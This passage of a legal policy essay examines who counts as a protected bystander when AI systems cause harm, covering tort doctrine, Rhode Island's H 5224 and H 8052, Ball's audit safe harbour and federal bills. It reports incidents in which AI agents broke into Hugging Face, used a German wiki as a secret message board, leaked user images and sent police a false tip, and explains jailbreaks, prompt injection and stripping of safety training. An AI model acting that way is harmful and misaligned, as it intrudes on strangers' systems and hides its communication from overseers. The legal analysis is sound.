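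Events in 2026 have weakened Ball's suggestion that such cases are rare. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that OpenAI has admitted to several incidents besides the Hugging Face break-in. Its agents took over a German wiki to use as a secret message board, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users, and got into a non-public Medicare portal run by the Australian government. Harm to strangers could still be a small share of all harm from AI.

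The incidents reveal a gap in Ball's proposal. OpenAI was testing its own agents when they broke into Hugging Face, so there was no commercial customer and no sales contract that could have included a clause to protect strangers.

Even when there is a customer, a contract may not protect bystanders. The travel-software company and the engineering firm could agree to a clause compensating people like Ruth Keller, but neither would gain much from it unless the law would otherwise make them pay. Cullen made the related point that the terms a stranger would accept depend on what tort law would give her without a contract. Legislators could require compensation clauses, much as most American states require drivers to carry insurance that pays the people they injure. Ball suggests minimum standards for contracts, although mainly to protect users. A compulsory clause could get money to Keller faster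 than a lawsuit, but it would be a poor exchange if the shield took away her right to sue and the clause covered only part of her loss.

### Do users really choose?

Most people who use a chatbot have never negotiated its terms of use. Ball concedes that consumers have little or no power over the terms of software contracts. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) are typical. SpaceXSI is a newer name for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok. Users accept the terms just by using the service. They agree to take disputes to a court in one of two Texas counties and, as far as the law allows, to give up class actions.

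Judges do not always treat this as real agreement. On 22 October, a federal court in California refused to enforce an arbitration clause against Rose, a Grok user (Goldman 2026, *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases*). He had clicked a button marked "Sign up with email", and the notice about the terms was at the bottom of the screen, where he had no reason to look. Another ruling against xAI, in August, concerned both the sign-up and the chat screens, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*.

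Other users have lost in court. On 15 October a New York federal court held a man to the terms of X, Musk's social network, partly because he had clicked "Got it" on a pop-up about changes to the terms. Goldman doubts that clicking such a button counts as agreement, and notes that the man had no lawyer.

Even when clicking "I agree" is legally valid, it is weak evidence that someone accepted a danger. For example, a person who agrees to bring any lawsuit in Texas has not obviously agreed to let an AI agent delete her files. The better reasons for excluding ordinary consumers are that they benefit from the product and can stop using it.

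Those reasons are weaker for employees. The office manager who gave the travel agent its task may have been told to use it, and her employer benefited from the time it saved. If she refused, she might lose her job. Workers' compensation would usually cover a physical injury, but probably not the harm if the agent leaked her private photographs. Children have even less choice when a school or parent hands them a chatbot. American law already gives children's consent less weight and usually lets them cancel contracts they have made.

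The definition could include both groups if it excluded only people who used the system freely. Courts would then have to decide how free each user was, which is much harder to establish than whether she knew she was using an AI. The working definition keeps the simpler test, but it leaves out some people who had little choice. They need protection under employment law, consumer law or the ordinary duty of care.

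Users also often cannot see the risk. Herbosch argues that well-informed buyers would favour safer agents without much help from the law. But developers cannot fully predict their own systems, so they cannot fully inform anyone else. He therefore favours strict liability for very complex systems, even towards the businesses that use them, with less compensation for careless businesses.

Logue goes further in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*. He argues that consumers misjudge risks and that insurance further weakens their incentive to choose safer AI products, because health and disability insurers do not charge more to people who use risky ones. Logue wants manufacturers and deployers to pay for all physical injuries arising from the use of AI, without proof of fault. In the invented example, the consumers he describes would be close to the last row of the table, where users add nothing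 to the developer's revenue and the monitor is never bought.

This is a good argument for giving users more protection. Clatterbuck and colleagues think developers owe users a duty of care that includes testing agents thoroughly and publishing the results. Neither point weakens the case for protecting strangers, who know even less about the system and do not get to use it.

### When a customer is also a stranger

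As AI spreads, almost everyone may become a user of some system. If using any AI system meant that a person no longer counted as a bystander, there would soon be almost no bystanders left.

The theory of reciprocal risk gives the idea some support. According to the Restatement's commentary, ordinary driving is not subject to strict liability partly because so many people drive and endanger one another. A developer might make the same argument about AI agents once most households have one.

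There are two good replies. First, common activities can still impose very unequal risks. Simons explains that the owner of a dog with a known tendency to bite imposes an unusual risk even on other dog owners. Similarly, a person who asks a chatbot for recipes endangers others less than a company that tests hacking agents with the safety filters off. Hugging Face used AI to detect intruders, but that did not impose a risk on OpenAI equal to the risk that OpenAI's attack imposed on Hugging Face.

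The second reply comes from the legal economist Shavell (2024), who thinks courts should not require an activity to be uncommon before they apply strict liability. People who only have to be careful do not pay for the accidents that happen anyway, so they may do too much of a dangerous activity, whether it is common or rare.

Using one company's model should therefore not reduce a person's protection from another company's model. If Ruth Keller used Claude to write letters, that would give her no control over a travel agent that ran on a different model.

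A harder case is a person harmed by someone else's use of a product she also uses. Suppose Keller had her own subscription to the travel agent that merged her records, and had used it to book a holiday the year before. The working definition, read literally, would exclude her because she had knowingly used the system. But none of the reasons for the exclusion would apply. She did not agree to the firm's task or benefit from it, and cancelling her subscription would not have kept the firm's agent out of her records. She would also have had little reason to pay more for a precaution against other customers' agents, since it would protect her whether she subscribed or not.

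"Use" is best read as the use that led to the harm. Section 24 works the same way, because it covers only people who are hurt as a result of approaching the danger. A woman with a season ticket to the zoo keeps her strict liability claim if an escaped tiger attacks her in her own garden. On this reading, the 53 ChatGPT users whose images leaked are bystanders to the agents that leaked them, although they are OpenAI's customers and may have claims under their contracts.

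Companies may still try to use an account's terms against its holder. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York, alleging that Grok had made explicit images of her and spread them on X. The company sued her in Texas under terms she had accepted when she opened an X account. In August 2026 it asked the Texas court to let its case continue, arguing that she had broken the terms by suing in New York (Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*). In a separate lawsuit, women sued over sexual deepfakes made with Grok. In September xAI failed to get that lawsuit paused or moved to Texas (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

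A clause about where to sue can make a case slower and more expensive for someone like St. Clair, but it does not determine whether xAI owes her protection from what other people do with Grok.

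## What if someone maliciously interfered with the system?

A person who deliberately makes an AI system cause harm is not an innocent bystander, but their tampering does not change anyone else's position. If a stranger hid instructions on a hotel's web page that led the travel agent to access the clinic's records, Ruth Keller could still ask whether the developer should have guarded against such instructions.

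American courts can reject a wrongdoer's claim without rejecting everyone else's. In *Barker v. Kallash* (1984), a teenager who had injured himself while building a pipe bomb sued, among others, a child who had allegedly sold him the firecrackers. New York's highest court rejected his claim because his injury came directly from his own seriously unlawful act. That reason would not have applied to a passer-by injured by the same bomb.

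The malice exclusion matters mostly for outsiders, because someone who defeats the safeguards of a system they are using is already a user rather than a bystander, whatever their motives.

### Four cases of tampering

If a man jailbreaks a chatbot (talks it past its safety filters) and gets it to write a computer virus that wipes his own laptop, he is not a bystander, and the developer's best defence is that he brought the loss on himself. In New York that defence might defeat his claim, as it did in *Barker*. It would be weaker against the family of a child who got round a filter on self-harm, because the filter is there to protect people like that child.

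Now suppose he sends the virus to a dentist and it destroys her patients' records. The dentist and her patients are bystanders. The developer's best defence is that a criminal chose to attack them, and that his choice came between the chatbot's answer and the damage. The developer might add that the criminal could easily have found a similar virus elsewhere, in which case better filters would have made no difference.

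The hotel web page is an example of prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an AI system will read. Ruth Keller and the clinic are still bystanders, and the engineering firm is still a user, although the attacker tricked it too. The developer would blame the attacker, and perhaps the travel-software company for giving the agent more access than it needed. The developer's best defence may be that it took reasonable precautions against an attack that nobody can block completely. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) thinks developers will probably never find a perfect solution to such attacks.

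Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download the models and run them on their own computers. In the last case, a criminal downloads one of these models, removes its safety training and uses it to attack a hospital. The hospital and its patients are bystanders. If he shares the modified model and someone else carries out the attack, neither he nor the attacker is a bystander. The developer's best defence is that the model used in the attack was no longer the one it released.

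### When a crime breaks the chain of responsibility

Three of these defences rely at least partly on someone else's crime. A crime that nobody could have foreseen generally frees an earlier careless party from liability. But under section 449 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a crime, even a deliberate one, does not free the careless party if the risk of that crime was the reason to be careful. For example, a guard who leaves a bank vault open cannot escape liability by blaming the thief.

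The rule helps a victim only if the defendant had a duty to guard against the crime, and courts do not always find one. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), a car owner left the key in the ignition, and a thief took the car and injured a man. California's Supreme Court held that the owner had no duty to protect the man from the thief's bad driving. In *Richardson v. Ham*, a year later, some young men started a bulldozer, could not stop it and abandoned it, and it ran through a house. The same court held that the bulldozer's owner did have a duty to protect strangers from people who might tamper with it, because a runaway bulldozer is extremely dangerous and the tampering was foreseeable.

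A lawyer for the hospital would compare a frontier model to the bulldozer. Developers can hardly call jailbreaking unforeseeable, since they build filters to resist it and pay people to try to get past them. The developer's lawyer would compare the model to the car, an ordinary and useful thing that a criminal happened to take. The bulldozer comparison seems stronger for a model that can break into computer networks on its own than for one that mostly drafts letters.

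In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, says it is still an open question in American law whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do. Even if courts recognise that companies have this duty, the dentist will need to prove that a reasonable developer would have done more and that this would have stopped the virus.

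Ball thinks negligence law is a poor way to deal with customers' misuse. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and nobody would sue an electricity company because a criminal used its power. Human intelligence lies behind everything people do, so a developer that sells something similar could foresee almost any misuse. Ball imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives drinkers human intelligence, and asks whether the person selling the water should be liable for everything the drinkers ever do.

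This is a strong argument against making developers pay for every misuse. It is less persuasive against a duty to take reasonable care, which does not require a company to prevent everything it can foresee. AI developers also have more control than a phone company, which does not normally listen to calls to check for fraud. Ball's own list of useful safeguards includes resistance to jailbreaks and monitoring for illicit requests, and he says only the developer can take primary responsibility for them. He also objects that judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would decide how much care is enough.

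Some cases will be difficult because the user and the system produce the harmful result together. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, expects that courts can often use existing rules on defective design and foreseeable misuse. But after weeks of conversation with a chatbot, it may be hard to tell whether a harmful answer came from a design flaw or from something the user did that nobody could have foreseen.

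### Shielding developers from state law

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, asks Congress not to let states "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". According to WilmerHale's *White House Releases National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the framework is not binding and creates no new legal obligations.

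The word "penalize" could cover only fines and other punishments, or also compensation paid to a victim. WilmerHale, a law firm, reads the recommendation as covering liability in general. Another law firm, Alston & Bird, finds it unclear what the recommendation would override. The framework also lets states keep enforcing "laws of general applicability" against developers, and ordinary negligence law is one. The dentist might therefore keep or lose her claim against the developer, depending on how Congress wrote the statute.

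The case for a liability shield is mainly economic. According to The Fulcrum's *Who's Responsible When AI Causes Harm?*, supporters argue that liability for every possible use would make AI too expensive to build in the United States and could drive the work to countries with weaker rules. Opponents reply that companies have little financial reason to make their systems safer if they face no legal consequences.

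Tran is concerned that state legislators might pass only narrow laws to avoid challenges under the framework's rule. California's SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have procedures for users in crisis, and Tran thinks a requirement this specific would probably survive the rule. A broader law, such as one requiring developers to monitor their systems and adjust the safeguards as people found new uses, would be easier to challenge as a penalty for what users do. Having only narrow laws would hurt bystanders, because such laws are most likely to miss new kinds of misuse.

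By autumn, members of the administration were speaking more favourably about lawsuits. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI czar David Sacks preferred existing liability law to new rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Bessent telling Congress that the best guarantee of safety would be that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". His remark does not settle whether creators should also be liable for what criminals do with their models.

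On 30 September, senators from both parties called for the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. One of them, the Republican Josh Hawley, wanted new AI regulation, which put him at odds with much of his own party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

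### A safe harbour for developers who pass an audit

Ball proposes that a government commission license private bodies to set safety standards for developers, who could volunteer for yearly audits. A developer that met the standards would get a safe harbour from tort suits over other people's misuse of its models. It would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the private body withdrew its certificate. If the commission revoked a private body's licence, every developer certified by that body would lose protection, so developers would have a reason to avoid lax bodies.

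The safe harbour does not cover a company's own use of its models. Ball gives the example of a model that escapes a secure environment inside the company and commits wrongs against outsiders. That closely resembles what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face the following year, so Hugging Face would have kept its right to sue.

The dentist would be worse off. If ordinary carelessness at a certified developer had let the man obtain his virus, she could sue only him, and he might have no money or be impossible to find. The audits might have prevented the attack, but if they failed to, she could be left without compensation. Ball suggests that lawmakers could restrict the safe harbour to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. That would help the victims of a catastrophe but not the dentist.

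Ball also criticises lawsuits as a way of compensating people. Only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, he writes, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries. But the vaccine programme pays injured people from a fund, and his outline doesn't include one. Adding a fund would answer much of the dentist's objection.

Another proposal, from the law student Pearson's article *Whodunit?*, would shield users from liability for negligence but leave them liable for intentional or reckless misuse. Pearson's example is an elderly blogger who innocently publishes a scandalous falsehood that an AI system made up. The shield is meant to encourage AI companies to catch careless uses themselves. If a legislature adopted it together with Ball's safe harbour, a stranger harmed by a user's carelessness and a developer's ordinary negligence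 might have nobody to sue.

### Who is responsible for an altered model?

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, gives developers much less protection. It treats the developer as the manufacturer of a product and excuses the developer only if someone else made a "substantial alteration" to the model. The developer must prove that the alteration changed the model's abilities, behaviour or risks in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen when it released or last updated the model, and that the alteration was the proximate cause of the harm. If it succeeds, the person responsible for the alteration becomes the manufacturer for that harm.

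Under the bill, a change does not count as a substantial alteration if the developer knew or should have known that releasing the model would enable it. This test does not consider malice, so the original developer might still be liable if a criminal stripped out the safeguards in a predictable way, and a hospital that adapted a model for good reasons might become its manufacturer if nobody could have predicted the effects. A company that publishes weights would find it hard to claim that it did not expect someone to remove the safety training.

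Jailbreaking and prompt injection usually leave the model itself unchanged, so the exception would rarely apply to them. The victim would still have to show that the model was defective. Courts would consider, among other things, whether its safeguards were reasonably robust against jailbreaks, prompt injection and the removal of safety training. The bill keeps the requirement of proximate cause, so a developer could still argue that a crime had broken the chain of causation.

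Ball objects that any liability regime would in practice become strict liability for developers who publish weights, because they could always have made a model safer by keeping the weights private. The model bill partly addresses this objection, since its standard is reasonable safeguards rather than the tightest possible. A court might still decide that no safeguard was reasonable if a criminal could remove it cheaply. Some developers would then stop publishing their most capable models, and researchers and small companies would lose access to them. But a developer cannot recall weights once people have copied them, which is a good reason to test, before publishing, what happens when someone removes the safeguards.

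The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, also covers deployers, the businesses between developer and user. They could be liable for unauthorised modifications or misuse, but could ask a court to dismiss them from the case if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).

The table shows how the three main proposals apply to the cases in which a stranger is harmed. In the column on the March framework, "penalize" is assumed to include compensation.

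| What happened | White House framework | Ball's safe harbour | Future of Life Institute bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user jailbreaks a chatbot and attacks a stranger | States could not make the developer pay | Protects a certified developer | Developer may be liable if the safeguards were too weak |
| An outsider's hidden instructions turn an agent on a stranger | States could not make the developer pay | Unclear, because the paper speaks of both "misuse by others" and "user misuse" | Developer may be liable if the safeguards were too weak |
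| A criminal strips a downloaded model and attacks a stranger | States could not make the developer pay | Protects a certified developer | Developer may be liable if it should have foreseen the stripping |
| A developer's own test agent attacks a stranger without being told to | No protection, because no third party broke the law | No protection | Developer may be liable if the model was defective |

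### How innocent must a victim be?

A careless victim can still be a bystander. Suppose the hidden instructions sent an agent into the files of a small accounting firm that used an obvious password. The firm loses $1 million, and a jury decides that it was 20% to blame. In most American states the firm could then recover up to $800,000. In many states, a victim recovers nothing once its share of the blame reaches or passes half, depending on the state. In a few, including Maryland and Virginia, a victim who was at all careless traditionally recovers nothing.

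These rules affect what the firm can collect, but the firm is still a bystander to the attack, because its bad password gave it no control over the agent and no benefit from the agent's work. If people lost their bystander status by being careless, a developer could search any victim's security for a lapse and would usually find one. Reducing the award already gives the firm a reason to choose better passwords.

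The attacker could not normally reduce what he owes by citing the firm's poor handling of its password, because courts have traditionally refused to let people who do deliberate harm rely on a victim's carelessness. If the firm sued a developer for negligence, though, the developer could raise the firm's carelessness.

Motive matters more when the victim did something to the AI system on purpose. A shop owner might hide a message on her website telling AI agents to leave. She wants to influence the agents but doesn't want them to hurt anyone, so if one of them misreads the message and deletes her orders, she is still a bystander under the working definition. She would not be a bystander if she had written the message to make visiting agents destroy their users' files.

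### Security researchers

Security researchers are harder to classify because they do some of the same things as attackers to find and report flaws. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the travel agent follows hidden instructions, so she puts a harmless test message on her own web page. When the agent reads the message, it unexpectedly wipes her server.

The researcher did not interfere maliciously, since she meant no harm, but she may have knowingly used the agent. If she opened an account to run the test, she clearly did. If she had no account, the case is borderline, but she deliberately got the agent to do something for her own purposes, which is close enough to count as use. Like a vet who treats a dangerous dog, she approached the danger as part of her work. It seems fair to treat her as a user for harm caused by her own test and as a bystander for any other harm. She could still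 sue for negligence if, for example, the developer had invited researchers to test the agent and concealed a danger it knew about.

A researcher would need to show more than a claim of good intentions to count as acting in good faith. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main computer-hacking law over good-faith security research. Its policy describes such research as testing designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to improve security. A court could look for similar signs, such as whether the researcher used her own accounts and data, stopped when she reached somebody else's, and reported the flaw.

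The policy does not protect researchers from private lawsuits. If the test message had sent the agent into Ruth Keller's records, Keller would have been a bystander, and she could have sued the researcher for negligence even if the researcher meant well.

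## How do laws and bills define the protected outsider?

The law has no standard definition of an outsider to an AI system. Rhode Island's 2025 bills protected "non-users", and their 2026 successor covers anyone an AI system injures. In Congress, one proposal would help "third parties" and another would help victims of hacking. A model bill for state legislatures applies only to catastrophes. None of these proposals appears to have become law. Lawmakers had already defined similar groups for rockets, nuclear reactors and drones, and those definitions also differ from one another.

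### Rockets, reactors and drones

A company that launches rockets from the United States needs a federal licence and must normally carry insurance against claims by "third parties". Under 51 U.S.C. 50902, a third party is anyone except the federal government, the launch company, its customers, the contractors and subcontractors of all three, and crew, government astronauts and passengers. For example, a farmer whose barn burns down in a launch accident is a third party.

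Contractors and customers are excluded as third parties only if they were "involved in launch services". A firm that cleans the launch company's city offices is a contractor, but it can still claim as a third party if the rocket falls on one of its vans. The working definition gives a similar result if "use" means the use that led to the harm.

The businesses on the list must each sign a waiver agreeing to bear their own losses and those of their employees. Passengers must consent in writing after the company has told them about the risks. Most of the people the statute leaves out have therefore had a chance to refuse, but employees have not, because their employers sign for them.

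Under the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on compensation for nuclear accidents, coverage depends on the type of claim rather than on who is claiming. The Act provides insurance and an industry fund, together worth about $16 billion, for "public liability", which means almost any legal liability arising from a nuclear incident. The exceptions are workers' compensation claims by people employed at the site, claims arising from an act of war and, for some parts of the scheme, damage to the plant's own property. A household that buys the plant's electricity can claim like anyone else. A welder at the plant has to get workers' compensation from outside the scheme, but if another company's mistake exposed him to radiation, his lawsuit against that company can still count as public liability.

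Under the Act, plant operators can lose several defences, including that they were not at fault, after an accident that the regulator declares "extraordinary". They keep those defences against a claimant who intentionally and wrongfully caused the accident. This exception is close to the working definition's exclusion for malicious interference. The regulator has never declared an accident extraordinary, and it decided that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island did not qualify.

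European drone rules, set out in Regulation 2019/947, protect "uninvolved persons", meaning people who are not taking part in the drone operation or do not know the operator's instructions and safety precautions. The definition affects where a drone may fly, including how far it must stay from people on the ground, but does not determine who gets compensation.

Under guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, a person counts as involved in a drone flight only if she can decide whether to take part, broadly understands the risks and has reasonable safeguards. She must also be free to refuse and still stay at the event. An operator filming a music festival cannot rely on a loudspeaker announcement or a sentence on the ticket, and should ask each person for permission. By that standard, many people who click "I agree" under a chatbot's terms would remain uninvolved.

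The launch statute's list works because relatively few businesses take part in a launch, and each knows it is taking part. A frontier model may have millions of users and thousands of businesses building on it, many of them unknown to the developer. The drone test suits AI better because it depends on what a person knew and could refuse, but a court would have to establish those facts for each victim. Rhode Island's legislators started with a simpler test.

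### Rhode Island's "non-user"

In early 2025 Rhode Island Representative Lauren Carson and Senator Victoria Gu introduced a pair of bills, H 5224 in the House and S 358 in the Senate. The bills would make developers liable to "nonusers" when a system does something harmful that its user never intended, according to the General Assembly's press release, *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025). In the release, Gabriel Weil endorsed the bills as a way to protect "innocent people".

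H 5224, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), imposes strict liability on developers for injuries to "a non-user of the covered model". The injury must involve the kind of actual harm that supports a negligence claim, and defamation does not count. The model must have caused the injury by doing something that would be negligent, tortious or criminal if an adult human did it. Strict liability does not apply if the user, or a business that modified the model, intended that conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

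Many crimes and torts depend on a person's state of mind. Under the bill, courts must presume that an AI system had the state of mind a person would have had when acting the same way. The developer may try to disprove this, but not by arguing that AI systems cannot have mental states. Gilrein (2026), who represents the technology industry group TechNet in the Northeast, called the same presumption in the 2026 bill an "unworkable legal fiction". Without the presumption, however, an agent that used a stolen password might never count as having committed a crime, because nobody could prove what it intended. A court can compare the agent's behaviour with a person's without deciding whether the agent has a mind.

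Ruth Keller would meet most of the conditions. She was not a user, and she ended up in intensive care. A person who logged in to a clinic's system with somebody else's password and merged two patients' files without checking would have been negligent and would probably have committed a crime. The office manager could not have anticipated what happened.

The travel-software company complicates Keller's strict liability claim against the developer because it had "scaffolded" the model, meaning it built the software that let the model use tools and accounts. If the company could reasonably have anticipated that its agent would use any password it found, Keller would lose that claim. She could sue the company for negligence, but if it had taken reasonable precautions, that claim would fail too, and there might be no one who had to pay her.

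The developer also has two defences to strict liability. It can show that the model met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. It can also show that the model merely performed less well than its user expected, in a way that would not have been wrongful if a person had done the same.

H 5224 covers only very large models, trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million, and most versions derived from them. TechNet (2025) called the cost threshold arbitrary and likely to become outdated quickly. The criticism is fair, because as computing gets cheaper, an equally large and dangerous model could fall below the threshold. The thresholds also leave a gap for models given extra training that costs $5 million, which can be too cheap to produce a new covered model but too expensive to count as a minor variation on the old one. Someone harmed by such a model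 might have no claim under the bill, unless a court treated it as a copy combined with other software, which the bill does cover.

### What changed in 2026

Carson and three other representatives introduced a new version, H 8052, on 27 February 2026. This version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), no longer contains the word "non-user".

| | H 5224 (2025) | H 8052 (2026) |
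|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Non-users of the model | Anyone the system injures |
| Which systems | Very large models and most versions derived from them | Any AI system |
| Who is liable | Whoever trained the model or did a large amount of fine-tuning | Whoever trained or fine-tuned the system |
| When someone else's conduct excuses the developer | The user or a modifying business intended the system's conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it | The user or a modifying business intended it or caused it through negligence |
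| What the two defences block | Strict liability | All liability, including under existing law |

The change to the excuse would help Keller. Under H 8052, the developer would escape strict liability only if the software company had been careless, not merely because the company could have anticipated the agent's behaviour. In that case Keller could sue the company, but she would still bear the loss if it had no money.

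H 8052's change to the defences would make some bystanders worse off than they are now. Suppose a town's AI system fails to forecast a flood that a careful human forecaster would also have missed. A resident loses her house and later learns that the developer had carelessly skipped a test that would have revealed the fault. Today she could argue that the developer was negligent. H 8052 would give the developer an "absolute defense" because the system did as well as a person would have. The 2025 version would not have affected her negligence claim.

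The definition of a developer is no longer limited to frontier AI. A student who fine-tunes a small model at home would be liable on the same terms as OpenAI. Gilrein warns that people who release models openly could have to pay for uses they knew nothing about. Chenevert (2026), writing for a coalition of Rhode Island businesses, argues that whoever controls a step in a model's development should be responsible for that step. Restoring a size threshold would address the objection about small developers like the student, but not large developers' objections.

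H 8052 also contains a drafting mistake. Both defences apply to a "covered model", but the bill does not define that term because its sponsors removed the 2025 definition. A court would have to guess which systems the defences cover.

The House Judiciary Committee held H 5224 "for further study" on 11 February 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 5224* (2025). A Senate committee did the same to S 358 on 18 March, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Rhode Island committees often use this step to set a bill aside. LegiPlex's *Rhode Island House Bill H8052* (2026) records the new bill's introduction but no Senate companion. Unless H 8052 passes before a newly elected legislature takes office in January 2027, its supporters will have to refile it.

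### Who is the "user of the model"?

TechNet rightly complained in 2025 that H 5224 never defined "user of the model", leaving it unclear whether the phrase covered deployers, consumers or both. For example, a hospital might buy an AI system that answers a nurse's typed questions and changes a patient's chart. If only the nurse is a user, the hospital could sue as a non-user even though it chose the system. But if anyone who enters information is a user, a patient who typed her symptoms on a waiting-room screen might lose her protection.

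TechNet exaggerated in another claim, that developers would have to pay for anything built on their models, whatever other people did. The bill excuses the developer for some conduct by users and modifying businesses, and it requires proximate cause. But TechNet had a point about outside attackers. The stranger who hides instructions on a hotel's web page is neither the user nor a business that modified the model, so his malice would not trigger the excuse in either bill. The developer would have to argue that his crime broke the chain of causation.

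The 2026 text does not define "user" either, but the omission matters less because the word no longer determines who can sue. It still affects whose mistakes excuse the developer. If the hospital ignored obvious warnings that its system was failing, the developer would want the hospital to count as a user, and the patient might want only the nurse to count. A definition naming deployers would settle whether the hospital counts.

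Neither side seems to have treated the change as important. On 26 March, Chenevert's coalition still described H 8052 as a bill about harm to "non-users". Gilrein's letter to the committee six days later did not repeat TechNet's objection about users and focused instead on strict liability, the definition of a developer, the presumption about mental states, the defences and the difficulty of proving causation.

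Both versions handle a developer's own tests badly, because the developer is then also the user. Hugging Face would have been a non-user when OpenAI's agents broke into its computers. But under H 5224, OpenAI could have tried to escape strict liability by arguing that it, as the user, could reasonably have anticipated the break-in. Under H 8052, it would have had to argue that its own negligence caused the break-in. OpenAI would have been unwise to rely on either argument, since Hugging Face could have used it against OpenAI in an ordinary negligence case. Adding a sentence that says a developer's own conduct never excuses it from strict liability would fix the problem.

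### Trahan's "third parties"

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of her CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026. Lawmakers circulate discussion drafts for comment before introducing a bill. Targeted News Service, which distributes congressional press releases, gives the act's full name as the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act.

The draft concerns developers' liability for harm their agents cause. News reports describe the protected group differently. Wu writes that the proposal would make it easier for "third parties" to sue, while Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* refers to people "harmed by emerging artificial intelligence systems". The second description is broader because it includes a user whose own agent empties her bank account, and she is not obviously a third party.

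"Third party" can mean two things. In contract law, it means anyone who did not make the contract. The office manager who gave the AI travel agent its task would qualify in a claim against the developer, because she never signed an agreement with the developer. If the phrase means someone outside the whole activity, as in the launch statute, she would not qualify. Trahan could avoid a long dispute over the meaning by listing the people she wants to exclude.

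### The Hawley-Murphy hacking bill

Under the proposed AI Agent Accountability Act, liability would depend on what the AI agent did. The bill would make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by their agents. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy had introduced the bill. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

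The Taiwanese reporter 葉 (2026) writes in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute operators and developers. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

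The test for developers resembles negligence. Victims could meet it more easily than the reckless-design standard that Roll Call reported when Hawley announced his plans. Frontier developers routinely measure their models' hacking ability, so few could deny knowing about it. Their main defence would be that their safeguards were reasonable.

The existing Act allows "any person" who suffers damage or loss from a violation to sue if the case meets one of several conditions, such as a loss of at least $5,000 within a year or interference with someone's medical care. The second condition fits Ruth Keller's case well. A person can meet these conditions whether or not she uses AI. In *Theofel v. Farey-Jones* (2004), a federal appeals court held that people other than a computer's owner can sue, particularly if they have rights in the data stored on it. Keller might therefore have a claim over the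 damage to her record even though the clinic owned the computer.

The existing Act also bars civil claims for negligent software design. If Congress leaves that provision unchanged, developers will argue that it blocks the new claim for missing safeguards. The amended law should state which rule prevails.

A hacking law does not protect people whom an agent harms without hacking. The bill would probably not cover the false murder tip that Claude sent to Philadelphia police, because anyone could fill in the form. It would probably also not cover an agent that damaged files it had permission to open, unless a court decided that the permission did not extend to the damage.

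In October, the White House instructed AI companies to report and fix incidents. The instruction is broader than either bill, but vaguer. Eastland reports that the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to "remedy any and all harm" or face unspecified consequences. The statement did not define who counts as a victim or give anyone a new right to sue.

### The ARCH Act and the size of the harm

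The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a model bill that any state legislature could adopt. It lets "any person suffering catastrophic harm" sue, alone or as part of a class action, whether or not they used the system.

A harm counts as catastrophic if it involves at least one of the following:

- 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness to 500 people;
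- more than $1 billion in property damage within twelve months;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of something else vital to the state.

The phrase about who may sue is best read as allowing anyone who suffers part of a catastrophe to sue over their own part. The bill should say this explicitly, because the literal wording requires one person to suffer a hundred deaths, which is impossible.

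The deaths or injuries can come from a single event or from one developer's models over any twelve-month period. Ruth Keller could therefore have a claim under the Act only if the same developer's models had seriously injured at least 499 other people that year. She would also have to find out about those injuries, and the incidents in section 2 show how long a developer can take to notice even its own agents' behaviour.

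The bill would make only frontier developers liable. It defines them partly by a computing threshold, with a suggested value of 10²⁶ operations. Their models must also be able to perform tasks in at least two areas of human thinking and to cause a catastrophe. If several developers contributed to a model, a victim could collect the full amount from any of them, and the developers could then divide the cost among themselves. A developer that published its model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after the release.

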